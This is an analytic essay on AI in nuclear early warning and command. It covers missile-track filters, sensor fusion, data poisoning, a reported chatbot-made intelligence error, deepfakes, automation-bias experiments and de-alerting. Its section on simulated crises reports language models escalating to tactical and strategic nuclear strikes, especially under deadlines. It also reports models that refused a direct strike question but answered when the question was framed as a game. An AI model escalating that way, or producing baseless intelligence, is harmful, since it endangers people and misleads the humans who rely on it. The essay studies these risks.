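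The software's status is unclear. Sodders expected the Space Force to accept it for operations by March 2025, and C4ISRNET, a defence news site, also reported an early 2025 delivery date. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, wrote that it would go into the ground stations of the Space-Based Infrared System, the satellites that now provide most of the warning. No public announcement appears to have followed. Northrop Grumman's product page, *Ground Systems*, still calls the project a "concept" and claims a 70 per cent reduction. The Space Force may have delayed the software, dropped it, merged it into FORGE or started using it without an announcement.

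Once software has classified an object as a missile, it must link successive detections and project a path. In 1995, Russian crews had to track the Norwegian rocket for several minutes before they could see that it was heading away from them. A system that could project the path from fewer detections would shorten the wait. Tracking is much harder when several objects fly close together, as warheads and decoys do.

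### Fusion, intent and advice

The *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a request for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. It calls for AI that fuses live video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. Proposals are due by 24 September 2026. The software should display data within five seconds of its arrival, and preferably within two. It should attribute events to particular actors, attach a confidence score to each alert, and show its reasoning and the origin of its data. It should also send output directly to other machines, and support workflows ranging from those in which an analyst checks every alert to those that are fully automated.

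The Pentagon is requesting prototypes, and the AI system may never become part of the nuclear warning chain. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links it to missile defence, where operators with too few interceptors must quickly choose which targets to engage. But the design would combine data that the nuclear chain has traditionally kept separate, and missile defence and nuclear warning share many satellites and radars.

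The request also covers "predictive threat behaviors", which belong to the fifth step, where software would infer intent rather than report what a sensor has detected. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements to describe growing American interest in operations "left of launch", meaning action against a missile before it leaves the ground. It argues that AI is increasingly part of the systems meant to predict a nuclear launch. A mistaken prediction could lead to a pre-emptive strike even without a false missile track. Dual phenomenology would not help, because neither a satellite nor a radar can confirm or refute a launch that has not happened.

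At the last step, AI would propose responses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a later meeting with more than 60 participants. It lists eight possible uses of AI in nuclear forces, including advising the president and drafting war plans. The participants thought decision support could pose extreme risks and research and development was less risky.

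The two gatherings differed somewhat on sensor fusion. In 2025, participants counted early warning among the low-stakes uses, at least as long as it relied on rule-based software. A year later, participants thought that using AI to integrate early-warning data might increase the risk of accidental error. Both positions make sense if the risk comes mainly from replacing rules that an engineer can inspect with rules that software has learned.

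### What is known about Russia and China

Outsiders know much less about Russian and Chinese systems. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Pranay Vaddi points to Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", as an early case of automation in nuclear command. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to get launch orders to its missiles even if an attack had destroyed the leadership. It predates modern machine learning, and there is no good public evidence that Russia has added any to it.

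The Pentagon's published figures on Chinese early warning cover its speed but not the software China uses. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement leaves both countries free to use AI in every earlier step.

Secrecy adds another danger. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that governments would assume the worst and conclude that an adversary had connected its early-warning system to automated launches. A government that believed this would have reason to fear its opponent's false alarms as well as its own.

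### How learned software could raise a false alarm

No country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. The real tracks in the American archive presumably come from tests, space launches and regional wars. To teach software what a full attack looks like, developers would have to simulate one, and the software would learn the simulation's assumptions. Software trained on simulated mass attacks might dismiss a report of five missiles, as Petrov did in 1983. He was right, but the same judgment could be wrong if the missiles were a small opening strike meant to blind radars.

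Learned software also becomes less reliable when conditions differ from those in its training data. Northrop Grumman trained its filter on data from satellites in one type of high orbit. The Space Force plans to also feed FORGE data from satellites in medium and low orbits, which will view the same launch from other angles, against other backgrounds and for shorter periods. The September sunlight over Montana shows that an uncommon alignment can defeat a system that works on other nights. A classifier trained without an example of that alignment would have little basis for recognising it.

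Missile warning software may report high confidence even during a war, when its sensors face debris, jamming and unfamiliar missiles. A score of 99 per cent should mean that the system is right 99 times in 100 when it gives that score. Developers can check this for ordinary tracks, because they have thousands of them and eventually learn what each one was, but they have no comparable record for attacks. The Defense Innovation Unit's demand for confidence scores is sensible, but scores calibrated on peacetime data could mislead an officer in wartime.

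Fusion creates the conditions for shared error. Suppose a satellite system falsely reports an attack with probability *p* on a given day, a radar system does so with probability *q*, and a fault common to both occurs with probability *s*. The chance that both report the same false attack is then approximately:

*p* × *q* + *s*

If two independent warning systems each have a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm on any given day, both should give a false alarm on the same day about once in 2,700 years. A shared fault that triggers both, with a daily probability of one in ten thousand, shortens that to about 27 years. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a rare shared fault can matter more than the accuracy of either system.

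A single model that processes both streams could cause such a fault without any hardware failing. In training, it would learn that a satellite detection usually precedes a radar detection. When the satellite then reports a false launch, the model might interpret an ambiguous radar echo as the expected missile. An officer would see two sensors in agreement, although the satellite report had partly shaped the radar result. FORGE raises a milder version of this concern, because a mistake in its common software could affect several groups of infrared satellites at once. Radar would remain a separate check as long as its data reached crews by another path.

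When AI systems copy from one another, a single error can look like independent confirmation. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* gives a hypothetical example that resembles the false alarm of November 1979. Planners insert a fictional missile strike into an exercise. One AI assistant summarises it, another turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The exercise label disappears along the way, and an officer receives three consistent documents about one invented event. The article proposes labels that stay attached to data, access rights that expire when an exercise ends, and trials in which testers deliberately introduce faults. An officer with only the three documents would lack the raw sensor data that exposed the 1979 error.

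An adversary might also try to deceive the software. Participants in the 2025 workshop considered the risk of data poisoning high, meaning that someone could tamper with the examples a system learns from so that it later misreads a particular pattern. Someone who knew which features a missile filter relied on could instead fly an object that imitated them, or alter a real missile so that the filter discarded it. States have more reason to hide a strike than to fake one, because few governments would want to convince a nuclear power that it was under attack. But a third party that hoped to set two enemies against each other would have more reason to fake one.

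### Invented reports and forged videos

Language models, the software behind chatbots, generate text that is statistically likely to follow their input. They sometimes produce fluent statements with no basis in their sources.

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI chatbot's error reportedly brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN disclosed the incident on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* describes how the error spread. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons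 programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.

Commanders treated the report like any other. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it and called off the operation. One source said the report "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that similar errors had happened before, according to CNN's sources.

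The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. If the account is right, the second use of AI mattered as much as the first, because commanders could not tell from the standard format that the central claim came from a chatbot. Nothing suggests that such a report could enter the missile-warning system, which handles sensor data. But intelligence reports shape how leaders interpret a warning. A president who had just read that China was moving nuclear components might more readily believe a warning of a Chinese launch.

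The policy analyst Erin Dumbacher argued in Foreign Affairs that forged material can reach leaders without passing through any official channel. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* summarises her argument in Bulgarian. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a fabricated video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. In 2023 another forgery led people to believe that President Putin had interrupted state television to announce a general mobilisation. Dumbacher notes that President Trump sees such videos on his phone and sometimes reposts them. She fears that a forgery could convince the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy was about to strike first.

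A Romanian summary, Digi24's *Apocalipsa deepfake și „halucinațiile” inteligenței artificiale*, includes a more specific scenario, in which an American leader mistakes a Russian test of intercontinental missiles for an attack. The satellites and radars would correctly detect a launch, but the forged message would make it look like an attack. Neither of the known forgeries is reported to have fooled a head of government. They show that a convincing announcement of war can circulate widely, but the idea that one could lead to a nuclear decision remains conjecture.

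### What better warning software could prevent

False alarms are both a reason to use AI in early warning and a reason people worry about it. Agahi (2026) describes two promising uses in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also check sensor readings for patterns that indicate a broken component or unreliable data.

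Software that looked for contradictions between the displays and the sensors could have flagged the fault behind the June 1980 false alarm within seconds, before SAC's bomber crews started their engines. A well-chosen fixed rule, like the one SAC later gave its duty officers, could have done the same. The 2025 workshop's organisers recommended comparing AI with simpler changes that might achieve as much at lower risk.

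AI has more to add when a sensor has detected something real that is hard to identify. A classifier trained on examples of reflected sunlight might have rejected the Soviet warning of 1983, but only if someone had already collected those examples. In 1995, software could have searched the Norwegian notices and matched the launch site and time to the track on the Russian radar. Language models are fairly good at this kind of routine work.

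Better classification could improve a warning system greatly, and few other changes could improve it as much. In an illustrative case, a real attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any year, and the warning system never misses a real attack but produces one convincing false alarm a decade. Only about one alarm in a hundred would then be real. If better classification removed nine-tenths of the false alarms, leaders would face one every century instead of every ten years.

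Even then, about ten alarms in eleven would be false. Crews might find these harder to recognise, because they would be the ones the improved software had failed to screen out. A long record of accuracy would also encourage people to trust the next warning. Agahi notes that even software that detects launches reliably may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. Better sensor processing would therefore help most with false alarms caused by sunlight, debris and faulty equipment, and least with a real missile whose purpose is unclear.

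### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested the last step, advice and decision, by having language models play national leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 paper that reviews this research, describes the best-known early experiment, which Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024. They instructed five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers in simulations involving invasions and cyberattacks. All five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions remained more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. Developers have since replaced all five models several times.

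In another 2024 experiment, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both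 sides moved at the same time.

No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Payne found that strategic nuclear attacks, the largest kind, were rare. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* gives more detailed figures but describes the 95 per cent figure inconsistently, first as the share of games with nuclear strikes and then as the share with "nuclear signalling". The second reading is safer because signalling includes threats. The magazine also reports that Claude initiated smaller, "tactical" nuclear strikes in 86 per cent of its games and GPT-5.2 in 79 per cent. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in 14 per cent of its games, or about two, while Claude never did.

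Deadlines changed the results sharply. Payne set a time limit in twelve of the games and none in the other nine. His percentages and head-to-head scores imply the following wins, which exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

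GPT-5.2 seemed passive in open-ended games. But Payne observed that when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose, it became a "calculated hawk" prepared to use strategic nuclear weapons. The deadline created pressure similar to that behind launch on warning.

The numbers are small, however. If deadlines made no difference, randomly reshuffling GPT-5.2's results would still produce a gap this wide about one time in sixteen. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes from the others, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Payne's deadlines also differ from the pressure on a president facing a missile warning, who has too little time to think. They limited how long the crisis could last, and a language model does not feel hurried the way a person does.

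Simulations provide limited evidence about nuclear command. In Payne's games, the models made the decisions themselves instead of advising a human who could overrule them. The games also did not test whether a model would believe a false missile warning. The closest equivalent was a rule that occasionally, at random, replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. The opponent saw this action but did not know it was unintended, so the rule may have caused some of the recorded escalation.

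The models may also be responding to the fact that they are playing a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether the language of a prompt affects such decisions. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the researchers presented the same choice as a move in an academic game. In that game, the side with nuclear weapons wins outright by launching, and its opponent cannot retaliate. A model's willingness to launch under those rules is weak evidence of what it would recommend to a real commander.

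These experiments undermine the assumption that a model that seems restrained in one setting will remain so in another. A military that tested an AI adviser only in exercises without time pressure could miss the behaviour that Payne saw under deadlines. The experiments cannot establish how likely AI advice is to start a war.

### Would a leader listen?

Some specialists think this concern is overdone because no leader would defer to a machine about nuclear weapons. At the 2025 workshop, participants with government experience made a version of this argument, saying that people who run nuclear command systems avoid risk and that bureaucracy and outdated equipment slow every change. Much of the American system is too old to support AI in operations soon. Some participants added that national leaders tend to be older and may be less inclined to trust AI. Vaddi recalls that nuclear specialists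 in government wondered why they should discuss AI at all when they had so many practical problems.

Others at the workshop disagreed and said that leaders are often more accepting of AI than their staff. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language summary of an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, reports that shrinking reaction times have led some experts to propose an AI-run Dead Hand, which would guarantee retaliation if the command system failed. Orlando opposes the idea and argues that human judgement has repeatedly prevented disaster.

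The sceptics are probably right about the launch decision itself in the United States for the foreseeable future. Presidents have little reason to give up that power, and official policy requires a human to make the decision. Their argument is much weaker for the earlier steps. The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship had not decided to trust a chatbot, because they did not know one was involved. A president could likewise refuse all advice from AI and still receive a briefing based on tracks that software had selected, combined and scored before any officer saw them.

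## How people judge a machine's warning under time pressure

The argument for giving leaders more decision time rests on the assumption that people catch more of a machine's errors when they have longer to think. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, mostly by giving volunteers an AI system's advice on small problems to be solved in about a minute or less. In some experiments, people under time pressure followed bad advice more often. But in the largest test of extra time, the added seconds had almost no effect on their own.

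Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. A warning crew with this bias might act on a false report of an attack, or overlook a real missile because the software raised no alarm. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's answer when they have good reason to trust it.

### Two air-defence disasters

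In 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in two separate accidents, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to both human and machine failures. The Patriot's software tracks objects in the air and helps crews distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles, including anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The accidents began with an error in this automated aid, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the problem worse.

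A Patriot crew faces a small version of the silo problem. If an anti-radiation missile really is approaching, a crew that waits may lose its radar, so it has a strong reason to fire on the machine's warning. More time would probably have helped in 2003, because somebody could have checked which friendly aircraft were in the area. But the crews would have had to look for that evidence, and their organisation's habits discouraged that.

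In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, made the opposite mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they show that people under pressure do not always accept the machine's output.

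### What hurry does to bad advice

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that hurry can increase automation bias. American volunteers chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle showed all the information they needed, including the alien's symptoms and the rules for treating it. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise it recommended either a correct but inferior medicine or a wrong one.

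The larger of the two experiments had 316 participants, about half of whom worked under two timers. One counted down the twenty-minute session and the other a recommended sixty seconds for each puzzle. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or inferior. It also shows their average score, with half marks for an inferior medicine.

| When the AI's advice appeared | Bad advice followed, no timer | Bad advice followed, timer | Score, no timer | Score, timer |
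|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 66% | 51% |
| With the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| After the participant's own answer | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |
| A random mix of these | 50% | 44% | 73% | 73% |

People who saw the advice with the puzzle spent 41 seconds on each puzzle with the timer and 76 seconds without it, and they followed much more bad advice when timed (p = 0.008). The increase was smaller among people who had first committed to their own answer, and the mixed group showed no increase.

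The scores help to explain why hurried people rely on a machine. The timer lowered participants' scores by 15 points without AI, but by only three when they could see its advice from the start. Relying on the AI protected their average performance but let more of its errors through. That might be a reasonable tradeoff for a doctor with a crowded waiting room, but it is a poor one in missile warning, where a single uncaught error could matter more than thousands of correct answers.

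Some people were consistently more inclined than others to follow bad advice. Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would do so in the second half of a session from their behaviour in the first half, but personality questionnaires were of little use. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, the more compliant half of participants scored 55 per cent when they saw the advice first and 70 per cent when they answered before seeing it. A warning crew may be unable to answer first if its tracks have already passed through software.

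Swaroop and colleagues also cite experiments by Cao and colleagues, in which people gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then reconsider. They usually followed the AI less when they had less time to reconsider. One way to reconcile these results is that people in a hurry favour the first answer they see or think of. Psychologists call this anchoring, because people start from an initial answer and, under pressure, stop adjusting away from it too soon. That initial answer can be a machine's verdict or a sailor's conviction that an enemy aircraft is approaching.

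The smaller experiment, with 159 participants, produced a weaker result. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Among people who saw the advice with the puzzle, the share of bad advice followed was 51 per cent without timers and 56 per cent with them, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.13). The result seems to be weaker partly because people who had worked under a timer kept hurrying after it disappeared.

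Warning crews might do the same. Officers who had spent years rehearsing a decision in minutes could keep that pace even if their government gave them hours. Puzzle-solvers are weak evidence about soldiers, but Podvig's criticism of the rigid procedures that crews followed in June 1980 gives the idea some support.

### Fifteen more seconds

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) directly tested the effect of extra time. The researchers asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a course from ten facts about each student, such as past failures and weekly hours of study. After some practice, participants judged 36 cases with the AI's prediction in view and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight of these cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, creating an error that a trained participant had a fair chance of noticing.

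Participants disagreed with the planted errors 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. A straight line fitted to the results for all four time limits gives a gain of about 15 percentage points for the extra 15 seconds, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 1.5 to 27. Extra time therefore probably helped, but the benefit could have been very small.

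The results for the other 28 cases are less encouraging. Only 58.3 per cent of all the predictions participants saw were correct, so the AI must have made about seven mistakes of its own besides the eight planted ones. Yet in these 28 cases, participants disagreed with only about one prediction in ten, whatever the time limit. Even if every disagreement was justified, they missed more than half of the AI's own mistakes. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that participants knew about as much as the AI in these cases, or less, and so could not improve on its predictions.

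In a second experiment, with 479 people, participants saw ten facts about each student, while the AI used only seven. Some groups had the same time for every case or a random allocation. Others had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, and one of these groups also saw a label that showed whether the confidence was high or low. The results below cover only the cases in which the AI was wrong and its confidence was low.

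| Group | Seconds for these cases | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | about 18 | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 25 | 37.5% |
| AI, more time and a confidence label | 25 | 43.8% |

Giving people seven more seconds improved their performance by about one percentage point. Adding the confidence label improved it by about six more, although the experiment cannot show whether the label would have helped without the extra time. Neither gain came close to offsetting the harm from the AI's wrong prediction, since people who never saw the prediction did 24 points better than people who saw it and had the same 25 seconds.

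Overall accuracy was between 61 and 62 per cent for every group, so it showed none of this. A military that judged an AI adviser by its users' average performance could miss the harm.

Time pressure did not increase agreement with the AI in this experiment either. When the AI was confident, people with 10 seconds agreed with it 84 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for people who had about 18 seconds for every case. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that participants who received long pauses only for the AI's least certain predictions began to distrust all of its predictions. If a government built a long pause into its response to machine warnings, crews might similarly come to doubt even accurate warnings.

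The difference between the two experiments probably comes from the errors. The planted errors contradicted facts that participants had learned to interpret, so participants could catch them by looking for a few more seconds. The natural errors were less obvious. In the cases where the AI was wrong but confident, even people working without it were right only 29.8 per cent of the time.

### Time compared with independent evidence

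Rastogi and colleagues express anchoring as a modified version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence. Applied to a missile warning, it becomes:

odds of an attack = (prior odds)^γ × (machine's report)^β × (other evidence)^α

The prior odds are what the officer believed before the warning. Each of the other two terms is how many times more probable that report or evidence would be during an attack than without one. For a perfectly rational officer, all three exponents equal 1. An officer who gives the machine too much weight has a β greater than 1.

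In an invented example, an officer puts the prior odds of an attack at one to 10,000, and the machine's alarm is 1,000 times more probable in a real attack than in peacetime. After the alarm, the chance that the attack is real is about 9%. The officer then checks a separate, independent sensor, which shows nothing. That blank reading is 100 times more probable if there is no attack, so it lowers the chance to about 0.1%.

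| Evidence | Officer weighs the machine correctly (β = 1) | Officer overweights the machine (β = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 9% | 76% |
| Alarm, and a separate sensor that shows nothing | 0.1% | 3% |

A moderate bias makes an alarm that is probably false seem probably true. Time to reflect might bring the officer's β back towards 1 and lower the estimate from 76 to 9 per cent. The separate sensor lowers the estimate further, even if the officer remains biased. Similarly, in 1979 and 1980, direct sensor feeds showed within minutes that the alarms were false.

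The formula assumes that the machine's report and the other evidence are independent. If the same error affects both, the officer would count it twice, and studying the same screens for longer would not reveal it.

AI might supply some of the extra time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, thought that well-designed automation could give decision-makers more time in a crisis, while poor designs could lead people to rely on the system instead of their own judgement. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), which brought together 20 specialists in July, warned that checking the AI's output may use up the time it saves. If software shortens the assessment of a warning by two minutes and a proper check takes three, the president has one minute less than before.

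Participants in the workshop also thought that putting a human in charge means little unless that person can challenge the machine and consult independent assessments, and has the authority and time to reject its recommendation. The experiments of Rastogi and colleagues fit that view, since people with more time still needed some reason to doubt the AI.

Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that a crisis may leave leaders no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which would at least tell a leader where to direct questions.

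### Can training help?

Horowitz and Kahn tested people on a task closer to military work. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and gave them ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

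People were 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft participants could see, so the result does not isolate the effect of time.

How much people knew about AI also mattered. After accounting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time, people with a moderate background 25 per cent, and people with the most 16 per cent. Trust in the AI seemed to rise with a little familiarity and fall with a lot. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the AI was sometimes right.

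Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

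Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. Kahn and colleagues also estimated the rates for only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, and got 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets' rate was still less than half the public's, but the risk was about twice the headline figure.

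The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because the trials seem to include cases where the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected the AI. The trial count supports this reading, since AI advice in 44 per cent of the cadets' five easier rounds would give about 519 trials, almost exactly the 516 analysed. The result is therefore weak evidence that military training leaves people too suspicious of machines.

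Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common, and because West Point selects its students. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials, against 4.6). This is sensible if the testing resembles the conditions of use, but no one can test missile-warning software against a real mass attack, so the same habit could lead operators to trust it too much.

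### From volunteers to warning crews and presidents

These experiments are a much better guide to how a person combines a machine's answer with their own evidence than to how often a real warning crew would make a mistake.

Unlike volunteers, crews train for the job, work in teams, and have long experience of events that turn out to be harmless. The cadets' results suggest that such preparation could reduce automation bias. But the AI in the puzzle and student experiments gave bad advice about 40 per cent of the time, which regularly reminded participants to be careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A filter that had worked for years might therefore make its operators less careful in a way that a short experiment cannot reproduce.

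Unlike the volunteers, who knew when advice came from an AI, a president would hear an AI's warning from a general. This might offer little protection against a false alarm, because people in Horowitz and Kahn's survey changed their answers most often when the recommendation came from a human analyst with extensive training and testing.

Leaders may also think differently from the public about automation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) presented British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public with a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia, accompanied by various nuclear threats. Members of the public thought an automated launch system made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the study found no such effect among the MPs. Surveys of politicians are usually small, so the study may have missed one. The result is still a reason not to assume that leaders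 share the public's caution.

The difference in decision time makes these experiments harder to apply to real launch decisions than the difference between participants and leaders does. Participants had seconds or about a minute for each decision, and extra time only let them consider the same information for longer. A leader with several hours could have engineers inspect a computer, ask another government what it had launched, or wait to see whether anything exploded. The experiments provide almost no evidence about the value of such checks, and they don't reproduce the fear, fatigue and arguments among advisers that might arise during those hours.

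Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt's Nuclear Biscuit experiment, named for the card that carries the president's identification codes, comes closer to the president's position. Participants use virtual reality to play a president who has been told of an incoming attack and must decide how to respond. This can put them under some of the pressure that an aircraft-identification task leaves out. To test whether more decision time helps, researchers would need to give some players minutes and others hours, make some of the warnings false, and let players ask for evidence that had not passed through the software behind the warning.

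## Ways to lengthen decision time

De-alerting gives a leader more time indirectly. It lengthens the time crews need to carry out a launch order, which is the last term subtracted in calculating decision time. If a crew needs a day to ready a missile that an attack would destroy in half an hour, the calculated decision time is far below zero, and nobody can launch that missile on warning. With no launch-on-warning deadline to meet, the president can wait for more evidence.

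*Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), quotes a disagreement before Congress in July 2012. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, said that silo missiles give a president the most time to consider options because they launch so quickly. General James Cartwright, a former head of STRATCOM, said that fast-launching missiles put "a severe constraint on presidential deliberation". Payne is right if the president has to fire before the attack lands, since a fast missile uses up less of the thirty minutes before impact, but Cartwright is right if the president can wait until afterwards.

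The US military studied about 100 de-alerting ideas in the early 1990s, according to Kristensen and McKinzie, and the details are still secret. The table lists the main published proposals, roughly from the least to the most extensive. Most of the times listed come from Blair's *De-alerting Strategic Forces* (2008) and the Scientific American article *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997).

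| Measure | Time to reverse | Could an adversary check it? | Effect on a launch after a false warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-targeting | Seconds or minutes | No | None |
| Dropping launch on warning from war plans | Days to restore procedures, but missiles stay ready | Barely | Discourages it |
| Safety switches in silos | Hours to days | Partly, with inspections | Stops it for those missiles |
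| Removing parts or blocking silo lids | Hours or longer | Partly, with inspections or seals | Stops it for those missiles |
| Submarines at lower readiness | About a day | Hardly, while they are at sea | Stops it for those missiles |
| Warheads stored near their missiles | Days to weeks | Yes, with inspections | Stops it |
| Warheads in central depots | Weeks to months | Yes, but the count must be exact | Stops it |
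| Retiring silo missiles | Years | Yes | Removes the main reason for it |

### De-targeting

In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. The missiles stayed on alert, aimed at the open ocean. An American missile launched by accident might fall into the sea, but a president who believed a false warning would order a launch against real targets. Blair and colleagues write that commanders can reload the target coordinates within seconds. They also write that a Russian missile launched without a programmed target would automatically switch back to its wartime one, so the pledge might not help even if a Russian missile were launched by accident.

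STRATCOM accepted de-targeting because it was easy to reverse and had "no deterrent or war fighting impact", according to a STRATCOM document that Kristensen and McKinzie quote. Critics dismissed the measure for much the same reason. Britain, France and China made similar pledges, and in 2000 all five countries declared that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at any state. They left the pledge out of their joint statement in 2010.

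### Taking launch on warning out of the plans

A government can give up launch on warning without physically altering its missiles. Planners would delete the prompt-launch options from the war plan, and crews would stop rehearsing them. Blair would also delete the massive attack options. He estimates that a government would need many days to restore the old procedures.

Under a policy of retaliation after detonation, a government would fire only after confirming a nuclear explosion. This requires more of NC3, because a president or a legal successor has to survive the first explosions and still be able to reach the forces. Blair counts this added requirement as an advantage, since it would push governments to build command systems that can survive an attack. A government would also have to decide what counts as confirmation, because a single explosion might be an accident or a terrorist attack.

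Alan Phillips and Steven Starr campaigned for this change under the name "No-LoW", short for no launch on warning. An article published by Science for Peace, a Canadian organisation, supports it with a short calculation. It assumes that a year's threat assessment conferences carry a combined risk of only one per cent that officers will wrongly conclude an attack is under way, and finds that the risk over thirty years would be slightly greater than that of one pull of the trigger at Russian roulette. The thirty-year risk is in fact 26 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for a six-chamber revolver. Hart and Goldwater counted four such conferences in eighteen months. At that rate, about one in 270 would have to end in the wrong conclusion for the annual risk to reach one per cent, and no one has the data to say whether that is too high or too low.

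Science for Peace also claims that No-LoW needs no verification. This is true of the benefit at home, because if the United States gives up the option, an American president is less likely to start a war over a false alarm, whatever Russia does. But Russia cannot see the change, so it has little reason to relax its own forces in return. Blair recommends changing the war plans, with the caveat that the other side would find the change hard to verify.

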